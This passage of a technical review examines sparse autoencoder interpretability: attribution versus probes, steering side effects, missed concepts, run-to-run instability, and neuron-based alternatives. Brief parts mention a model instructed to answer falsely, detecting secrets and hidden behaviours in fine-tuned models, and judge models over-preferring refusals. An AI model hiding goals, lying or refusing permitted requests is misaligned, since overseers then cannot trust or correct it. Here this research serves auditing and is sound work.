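Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the output of interest, here the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

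$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output rises as each number in the activations increases. Multiplying each of these rates by the edit to that number and adding the results gives the predicted change on one prompt, and $E$ averages this over prompts. One backward pass, as used in training, computes the whole gradient. The prediction is accurate for very small edits and rougher for larger ones, because the gradient can change as the activations change.

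The other prediction uses only observed activations and outputs. The researchers regress the output on the latent's score at the last token, which is how far the activation there points in the latent's direction $d$. If the slope is $\beta$, the probe-implied change is

$$\rho(\Delta) = \beta \, E\left[d^\top \Delta_{\text{last}}(H)\right]$$

The predicted change in the output is the slope times the average change that the edit makes to the score. With a slope of 0.5, an edit that raises the score by 2 is predicted to raise the output by 1. Researchers rarely write this calculation down, but anyone who expects a strongly correlated latent to have a strong effect is relying on something like it.

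### Why ordinary prompts can't settle the question

Suppose a model's activation has only two numbers, so that each prompt is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the model's output. If all ordinary prompts lie on a straight road from west to east, comparing them shows how the height varies along the road, but not whether the ground rises or falls to the north. The prompts therefore give no information about what happens when steering pushes the activation north.

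The proof constructs other landscapes that fit the same data. Let $x_1$ be a point on the road and $v$ a step of length one to the north. For any number $t$, define

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v^\top (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero everywhere on the road, so the output for every prompt stays the same, and so does every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient. But the slope towards the north changes by $t$, which can be any positive or negative number, so the data can't determine the size or the sign of the effect.

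Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, so they can change in many directions that the data don't cover. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so each covered at most ten directions, and typically over 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside them. A larger set of prompts would cover more. The proof also allows for every function from activations to behaviour that fits the data, whereas a trained network has only one, and anyone with access to its weights can calculate the gradient directly.

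### Three sources of error

A probe can also be wrong when the prompts do vary in the right direction. Guo and colleagues proved that the two predictions differ by exactly

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, $s$, comes from curvature. If the output is $x^3$ and the two prompts are at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, a linear probe fitted to them has a slope of 1. The curve has a slope of 3 at both prompts, so a small change to $x$ has three times the effect that the probe predicts.

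The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when the probe's score varies together with something the edit doesn't change. For example, two latents might always have the same activation, but only the second might affect the output. A probe on the first would have a slope of 1, but changing the first alone would not affect the output. The term also covers edits at tokens the probe doesn't use. If a latent is active only on the word "Turkey", a probe on the last token predicts that ablating the latent will have no effect.

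The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, appears when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose the output is $x^2/4$, and $x$ is 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other. Ablation changes $x$ by 0 and −2, an average of −1. The line between the two prompts has a slope of 0.5, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5. The gradient is 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, so the attribution averages −1. This is twice the probe's prediction because the edit is larger on the prompt where the output is more sensitive to $x$.

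The probe is right in this last example. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on the second prompt and does nothing on the first, an average change of −0.5. The gradient overestimates the effect because the curve flattens as $x$ falls. Attribution is also only a prediction, so researchers have to check it against real interventions.

### Predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues ran these checks on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one publicly available autoencoder for each model. The eleven tasks included capitals, birthplaces, antonyms and addition. The researchers selected latents on 7,063 prompts and used 1,755 others for the gradients and interventions.

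In one test, they ablated each selected latent by itself. The table gives the average error of each prediction, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, and how often the prediction had the right sign.

| Model | Error, gradient | Error, probe | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.026 | 0.329 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.097 | 0.216 | 91% | 22% |
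| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 | 0.196 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.009 | 0.308 | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than chance at predicting the sign only because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive on the last token, which is common. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to scores averaged over the whole prompt, this problem almost disappeared. The new predictions were still roughly 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution, and they had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of latents. The table therefore overstates the probes' errors, but probes still predict the effect of an edit poorly.

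The researchers also steered with the latents that had the largest probe coefficients. For tiny steps, attribution matched the real effect almost perfectly. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. The probe coefficients were about 130 to 400 times too large. When the step equalled the latent's highest activation, attribution still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that size, attribution was off by more than half for most of the latents FDFI had selected.

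Attribution also changes which latents look important. Guo and colleagues identified the selected latent with the largest effect per unit of steering in each of 28 combinations of model and task. For steps of one standard deviation, attribution ranked that latent first in all 28, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. Random choice would pick it in about 3. Attribution ranked the most effective latent first in 16 combinations when the step equalled the latent's highest activation, and in 5 when the step was five times as large.

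They then ablated sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Some of this advantage may arise because the researchers chose the attribution sets for their combined effect, which favours latents that move the answer the same way, while the other sets could contain latents whose effects cancel. Attribution sets had larger effects than FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average difference was too uncertain to rule out a tie. A discovery method may therefore find influential latents even if its ranking poorly predicts the size of their effects.

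### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had already proposed a low-compute way to choose latents by their effect on the model's output. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most, using the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. To get its output score, they boost the latent strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes the listed tokens.

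Few latents in the Gemma 2 models have both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores are common in early layers, and high output scores are common in late ones. One early latent is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is nearly zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late latent that promotes "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

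Arad and colleagues tested their filter on Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark, where SAEs had done badly. They discarded latents with an output score below 0.1. The table shows the overall scores, out of 2, at two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| SAE steering, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
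| SAE steering, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one latent, so the filter removes a concept whenever it discards a latent, and the filtered scores cover only the concepts that remain. Prompting still scores much higher.

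Steering with more latents doesn't reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that no existing method for selecting latents gave steadily better results as more of its top-ranked latents were used. Beyond some number, latents with little or opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Does steering one concept disturb others?

Most steering tests measure only the concept researchers are trying to change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured several concepts at once. They used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlations, most latents predicted only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten latents.

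For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", they took the latent that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured the effect on all the other values. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so a typical side effect would be about half as large as the intended one.

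When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, so the latents did not interfere with each other. However, each latent had side effects of its own that did not show up in the correlations.

The size of the push may have made the side effects worse, since Guo and colleagues found that gradients no longer predicted most effects well at five times the highest activation. The measurements also come from probes rather than the model's text, and a probe can detect a change that doesn't affect the output. The result is still a good reason to measure other concepts whenever a latent is supposed to change only one.

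### Does a latent have the same effect in every context?

A latent that matters for a task may still have no consistent effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B on up to 64 prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If the latent has a consistent effect, these changes should point in roughly the same direction.

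The researchers studied 239 latents that were active on nearly every example of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Only 3 had a consistent direction. They also examined latents from three SAEs, selected for linking cities to countries. Of the about 10,600 with enough prompts to judge, 25 had a consistent direction. These counts depend on the researchers' thresholds, and most of the 239 latents fitted none of the patterns they tested for. But so few latents had a consistent direction that a somewhat looser threshold probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

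Latents without a consistent direction can be important. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a jumble and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine latents, none of which had a consistent direction, cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% after removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for latents that help look up or copy something, since copying "apple" must raise the score of a different token than copying "car", and steering with a fixed vector can't reproduce that difference.

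All the language models in this section are pretrained, and none has more than 9 billion parameters. The only toy models are the three small functions that illustrate the sources of error. Some of the text is artificial. Mueller and colleagues' sentences come from a grammar, and several of Hoang and colleagues' tasks use random words or invented terms. Interventions might be more or less selective on ordinary text.

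### Matching the test to the claim

The practical rule is to test the claim that the researcher wants to make.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The latent is active when the behaviour occurs | Compare its activations on held-out prompts with and without the behaviour |
| The model relies on the latent | Ablate it on ordinary prompts, and ablate similarly active latents for comparison |
| Strengthening the latent produces the behaviour | Steer at the strength intended for use and read the output |
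| The latent changes only that behaviour | Measure other concepts during the same intervention |
| The effect is general | Repeat the intervention on varied prompts |

Some uses need only the first row. A latent that predicts deception without causing it could still make a good alarm.

For the other rows, researchers can use gradients to decide which latents to test. They need only one backward pass per prompt to get a prediction for every latent, so they can rank thousands of latents and then intervene on the top few.

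### What a successful intervention leaves open

As with Ferrando and colleagues' steering, a large change to a latent may cause behaviour that the model would never show by itself. The repeated "school" is an obvious case, but an artefact is harder to recognise when the text is fluent. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the latent within the range it reaches on ordinary prompts. They can also weaken the latent where it is already active and check that the behaviour weakens too.

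Ablating a latent by setting it to zero can also put the model in an unusual state if the latent is normally active on nearly every prompt. One alternative, which Guo and colleagues also used, is to set the latent to its average for the task.

An intervention within the normal range can still leave a latent's meaning uncertain. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about whether factual statements were true. They ranked latents by alignment with an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 22 of the top 200 latents were on both lists. Ablating latents from both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of latents from the probe's list alone and 1% for random ones. The gap between the first two was much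 smaller on held-out statements (12.2% against 8.5%).

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and the ablation removed only about 6% of the activation's size on average, so the edits hadn't simply broken the model. But of the 90 answers that changed in one run, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy didn't improve. Tiwari and colleagues interpret the ablation as removing part of the model's evidence that a statement is true. The latents could instead just make the model more likely to answer "True", whatever the statement. Having the model answer with other words, such as "correct" and "wrong" or "A" and "B", would help distinguish these explanations.

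## How reliable is the discovery step, and do other methods do better?

Held-out tests and interventions can reject false candidates, but they can't find a concept that the discovery step missed. Suppose sarcasm doubles the clicks on a headline, but no latent responds to it. Sarcasm won't be among the hypotheses, and the results won't show that anything is missing, since every proposed hypothesis may have passed its test.

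Researchers can count false candidates by testing them. To count missed concepts, they need data in which they already know all the concepts, and they usually have to make that data themselves.

### How many concepts do autoencoders miss?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading SAE designs on artificial data built from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although the vectors they rebuilt reproduced about 71% of the variance in the originals. An SAE can rebuild a vector quite well from the wrong latents because different combinations of latents can add up to nearly the same vector.

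Results like this depend heavily on the artificial data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated activations that each had 768 numbers and about 60 active concepts, and varied the total number of concepts. They paired each latent with a true concept and measured the similarity of their directions, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows results for two SAE designs when all concepts were equally common.

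| Concepts in the data | TopK: similarity | TopK: variance explained | ReLU: similarity | ReLU: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 81% | 0.98 | 66% |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 65% | 0.97 | 63% |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 40% | 0.78 | 43% |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 40% | 0.37 | 27% |

Explained variance is a poor guide to how much an SAE has missed. With 3,072 concepts, the ReLU design found nearly all of them while explaining 66% of the variance. In the other study, the SAEs explained 71% but missed more than 90% of the features.

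Recovery also fell when some concepts were much rarer than others. Real text contains a huge number of concepts with very unequal frequencies, so real SAEs probably miss many of them. But nobody knows which artificial dataset most resembles a real model, so the 7–9% figure can't be used as an estimate for real models.

If the discovery step misses mostly rare concepts, that matters little for a study of headlines, because a concept found in one headline in 10,000 can't explain many clicks. It matters more in safety research, where the behaviour of interest may occur in one conversation in 10,000.

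### Would random latents score as well?

Real activations don't come with a list of true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on SAEs in which they constrained either the latents' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In sparse probing, which classifies texts with a few latents, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. In causal editing, which changes a model's output through its latents, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

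Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the learned weights in Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, scores on this task overlapped for trained and random weights. In the smallest, random weights scored noticeably lower.

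A control suggests why random networks score so well. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. An ordinary random network turns the word "dog" into similar activations each time, so an SAE can form a latent for "dog" and a language model can describe it accurately. Such a latent reflects the text and can appear even if the network has learned nothing.

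The range of tokens that latents respond to did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in random models mostly kept responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly and always including a randomized model for comparison. They also cite a chess study in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the problem may be worse for language, where a single word already carries a concept.

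How much this matters depends on the claim. A latent for the word "shocking" may be a good source of hypotheses about headlines, even if a random network would also have produced it, because researchers will test those hypotheses against click data. But a high description score is very weak evidence that a model has learned a concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a randomized network a very low bar. Its main proposal is that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives. The argument relies on a statistical idea called identifiability, which requires different explanations to predict different observations:

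$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two explanations, and $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta'}$ are the distributions of data they predict. If the distributions are the same, more data of that kind can't distinguish between the explanations. The paper argues that this is often the case in interpretability studies, and that the resulting explanation then depends on arbitrary choices such as the dataset or the method's settings.

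This approach suits the latents for unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found, because those latents might respond to missing knowledge or merely to unfamiliar names. A researcher who writes down both explanations can look for inputs where they predict different activations, such as a name the model has seen thousands of times without learning any facts about the person.

### Different runs find different latents

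In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Latents also differed across seeds in tests covering three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs, the type HypotheSAEs uses, were less stable than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even when both had the same number of active latents.

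The other 70% may still be valid. One run might have a single latent for protests where another has separate latents for marches and strikes. But if each run finds valid concepts that the others lack, any single run must be missing many. Researchers can pool the latents from several runs, but they then have to train more autoencoders and correct for more tests. The result also weakens Carlson's argument that a researcher would gain little by trying several autoencoders because they learn similar latents.

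Choi and colleagues blame part of the instability on the encoder, which computes all the activations in a single step. They replace it with sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best activations separately for each input:

$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wa - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the latents' directions, $b$ is an offset, and $a$ holds the activations. The penalty makes the active latents weaker than they should be, so the researchers re-estimate their strengths without it before updating the directions. They also penalize latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction, because the method otherwise learned thousands of duplicates.

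Sparse coding recovered the concepts almost perfectly on 16 artificial datasets, including those on which SAEs failed. The gains on real activations were smaller. Across two vision models and two language models, the directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their activations an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure.

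In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to match the true concepts, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. Agreement between runs still doesn't guarantee that the latents are correct. Sparse coding also seems to find finer concepts. It had five latents related to beer bottles, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass, while a ReLU SAE had one for beer bottles.

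Sparse coding didn't make probes better. On the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, probes with five sparse coding latents averaged an AUC of 0.78 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs on both models. Sparse coding also takes more compute to train. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models and didn't test whether it leads to better hypotheses about a dataset.

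### Does it matter if latents are unreliable?

Peng and colleagues reply to many of these criticisms that researchers test the final hypothesis on data they label directly, without using the latent, so the test can expose a bad candidate.

Testing claims separately is a good answer to worries about false candidates. If a latent appears in only one of five training runs but its description predicts clicks on new headlines, its origin doesn't weaken the hypothesis. The same is true of a latent that a random network would also have produced, as long as the claim is about the texts. Separate testing doesn't address mistakes by the model that labels the data, and it covers only the claims that someone tests.

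Supervised verification helps much less with missed concepts, partly because an unreliable latent may never reach the test. Suppose that 10% of texts contain a concept, and that 66% of these have a good outcome, compared with 50% of the rest. A latent is active on half of the texts with the concept and on an equal number without it. The good outcome then occurs in 58% of the texts where the latent is active and 51% of the others, which shrinks the measured difference from 16 points to 7. Detecting the smaller difference takes about five times as much data. The lasso may well drop the latent, even though labeling the texts directly for the concept would have easily confirmed it.

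The reply also doesn't help with concepts that no short description fits. Peng and colleagues define concepts through natural-language descriptions, so the workflow can't capture a pattern that people can't put into words. For example, readers might like a certain rhythm of short and long sentences that a language model describes only as "engaging style". That description would fail its test, and the pattern would be dropped from the results. When Movva and colleagues studied preference data, an average of 12 of 32 latents per dataset had descriptions that failed the check. Some of these latents were probably noise and others may have been real but hard to describe, and the check doesn't distinguish between the two.

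Researchers can roughly estimate how much the confirmed hypotheses leave out by comparing how well they predict the outcome with how well a model using the full embeddings predicts it. If the full model does much better, something is missing from the hypotheses. The gap doesn't show what is missing, and it can't reveal concepts that the embeddings lack.

### Language models that read the texts

The simplest alternative to an SAE is to give a language model some texts and ask what distinguishes them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. For the SAE approach, they ran each text through a language model with an existing SAE and used the latents' activations to label the text with thousands of concepts. Researchers can then compare two datasets by looking for latents that are active more often in one than in the other.

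This method found bigger differences between datasets than language models did, at between half and an eighth of the cost. It costs less because the activations need computing only once, while a language model has to read the texts again for each new question. It also identified biases more reliably. Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of ten frontier models and found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than the other nine. But finding bigger differences doesn't necessarily mean finding more of them, so the comparison with language models is weak evidence about missed concepts.

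Xu and colleagues measured misses directly by building two sets of US Congress bills that differed in three social policy topics and three topics about government and the economy. The task was to recover the three social policy differences with three hypotheses. The table gives the F1 between the texts that matched the hypotheses and the correct ones. The last column gives results for when social policy was rare in one of the sets.

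| Source of the hypotheses | Topics balanced | Social policy rare |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading samples | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Same, with each text's topic group given | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| SAE with ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| SAE with lasso adjusted for topic groups | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of randomly split texts | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Descriptions of correctly split texts | 0.71 | 0.68 |

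The SAE with an ordinary lasso beat the language model when social policy was rare, but it did no better than descriptions of randomly split texts, so it hadn't really found the differences either. The comparison is somewhat harsh on both methods, since neither was told to focus on social policy and the other three differences were just as real. This caveat doesn't apply to the language model that received the topic groups.

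Language models that read samples can still be the better choice for small datasets, as the comparison by Sengupta and colleagues suggested.

### Differences that change direction between groups

Some concepts are easy to miss because their effect is positive in one group and negative in another. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" indicates whichever party has the majority. In data with equal numbers of sessions under each party's majority, these opposite effects could cancel, making the phrase look irrelevant.

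Xu and colleagues tested such reversals with a second artificial dataset. Bills on five topics belonged to set A if they dated from before 2011 and to set B if they came later. For another five topics it was the other way round. An ordinary lasso gives each latent a single weight for both periods, so the differences cancel. The remedy is to add an interaction between each latent and the period. For one latent with activation $z$, the model's prediction includes

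$$\beta z + \delta c + \gamma z c$$

where $c$ is 1 for bills from before 2011 and 0 for later ones. The latent's weight is $\beta + \gamma$ in the early period and $\beta$ in the later one. If $\beta$ is −1 and $\gamma$ is 2, for example, the weight changes from +1 to −1. The lasso can now select a latent for its interaction alone.

The lasso with interactions had an F1 of 0.58. The ordinary lasso scored 0.36, slightly below the 0.38 for descriptions of randomly split texts. Language models that read samples scored 0.27 without the dates and 0.33 with them. Subtracting each period's average, which works for rare groups, didn't help here (0.34) because the lasso was still limited to one weight for both periods.

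Adding interactions for one yes-or-no grouping roughly doubles the number of weights, and each interaction is zero for every text outside the group. In the tests with rare topics, the lasso with interactions did no better than the ordinary one. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they expect rare topics or reversals. Xu and colleagues didn't try interactions on real datasets, because earlier work suggests that reversals are rare.

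The confirmation step also has to test each group separately. Even if someone proposed a concept whose effect reverses between groups, an overall test on held-out data would reject it, because its average effect is zero there too.

### Clusters and dense embeddings

Clustering did almost as well as HypotheSAEs at recovering topics in the original comparison, but much worse on headlines, where tone matters more. One reason may be that ordinary embeddings give researchers little control over which properties make texts similar, so texts tend to cluster by subject. With SAE activations, researchers can keep only the latents for a property such as tone and cluster the texts by those. Jiang and colleagues clustered documents this way, and their method also beat ordinary embeddings at retrieving texts with a given property. But researchers have to choose the kind of property in advance, which makes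 the search less open-ended.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several ways of extracting concepts from embeddings to explain how three language models chose between responses in over 27,000 pairs. SAE methods found substantially more interpretable concepts than the alternatives and predicted the choices about as well. The SAE in HypotheSAEs also improved the descriptions much more than the predictions.

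A researcher would be unlikely to think of some of these concepts beforehand. The models favoured detailed, formal answers to academic questions and disfavoured legal advice to take active steps such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. They also preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did, as earlier studies had found.

### Searching stored activations

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether training an SAE adds anything to the data it learns from. Their alternative, HARP, lets an AI agent search the data directly. They stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each with its surrounding text. The agent receives an activation from a new passage and has to work out what the activation represents without seeing the passage.

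It first retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads their texts. If many of the texts are about music, it averages their activations to get a direction $u$ of length one for music, and removes this direction from the activation $a$:

$$a' = a - (u^\top a)\,u$$

It then searches again with $a'$. If music has disappeared from the results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

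Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public general-purpose SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the first task, each method listed the five main concepts in passages from bills and Wikipedia articles, and a language model judged how well each list covered the content. HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the alternatives across the two datasets. The table shows the other tasks.

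| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Same, against similar texts without it (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering towards a concept (overall score) | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |
| Finding a secret word the model hides | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user gender a model assumes | 94% | 91% | 72% |

According to the paper's abstract, HARP outperforms both alternatives at eliciting secrets, but the oracle was better at finding secret words. HARP clearly beat the SAE on every task. However, detection and steering start from a known concept, and earlier benchmarks had already shown that SAEs do badly on such tasks.

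The result on bills and Wikipedia articles is the most relevant to discovery, but it doesn't test HypotheSAEs, which trains an SAE on the dataset and looks for concepts that predict an outcome. HARP's task was to describe one passage at a time from the average activation of its tokens. SAEs like the one tested learn from the activations of single tokens, so they may work poorly on an average over a whole passage.

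HARP also failed at first on the bills, because its database contained few legal documents and the searches returned nothing close to the bills' subjects. It did well after the researchers added a small set of other legal documents. Adding documents is much easier than retraining an SAE, which is an advantage of the method. But the researchers could fix the problem only because they knew what the bills were about. With unfamiliar data, the agent would probably have returned five plausible concepts, and nobody would have known which documents to add.

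### Individual neurons

Several studies from 2026 challenge the belief that led researchers to SAEs, that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP layers, which transform each token's activations separately, describe its computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do.

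In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that most neurons have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate half of the neuron. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis from preliminary audits. The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what the auditor regards as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

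Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements in a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since random text rarely resembles what activates the neuron. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, so the descriptions capture much of the neurons' effect but not all of it.

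In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An existing description, based on what activates the neuron, didn't mention the name. The researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

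*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to train anything to get them. Two teams studying the same model start from the same list of candidates, although they may describe them differently. This avoids the instability between SAE training runs, but the list may not contain the concept a researcher needs.

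The number of neurons to examine may also be large. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied and raise its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number per token rose about twentyfold, so a researcher explaining a single token has many more neurons to examine in the largest model.

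A concept can also be spread over many neurons, none of which represents it alone. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person who already knew the fact could recognize them as relevant, but someone searching without that knowledge would have to notice that they belong together.
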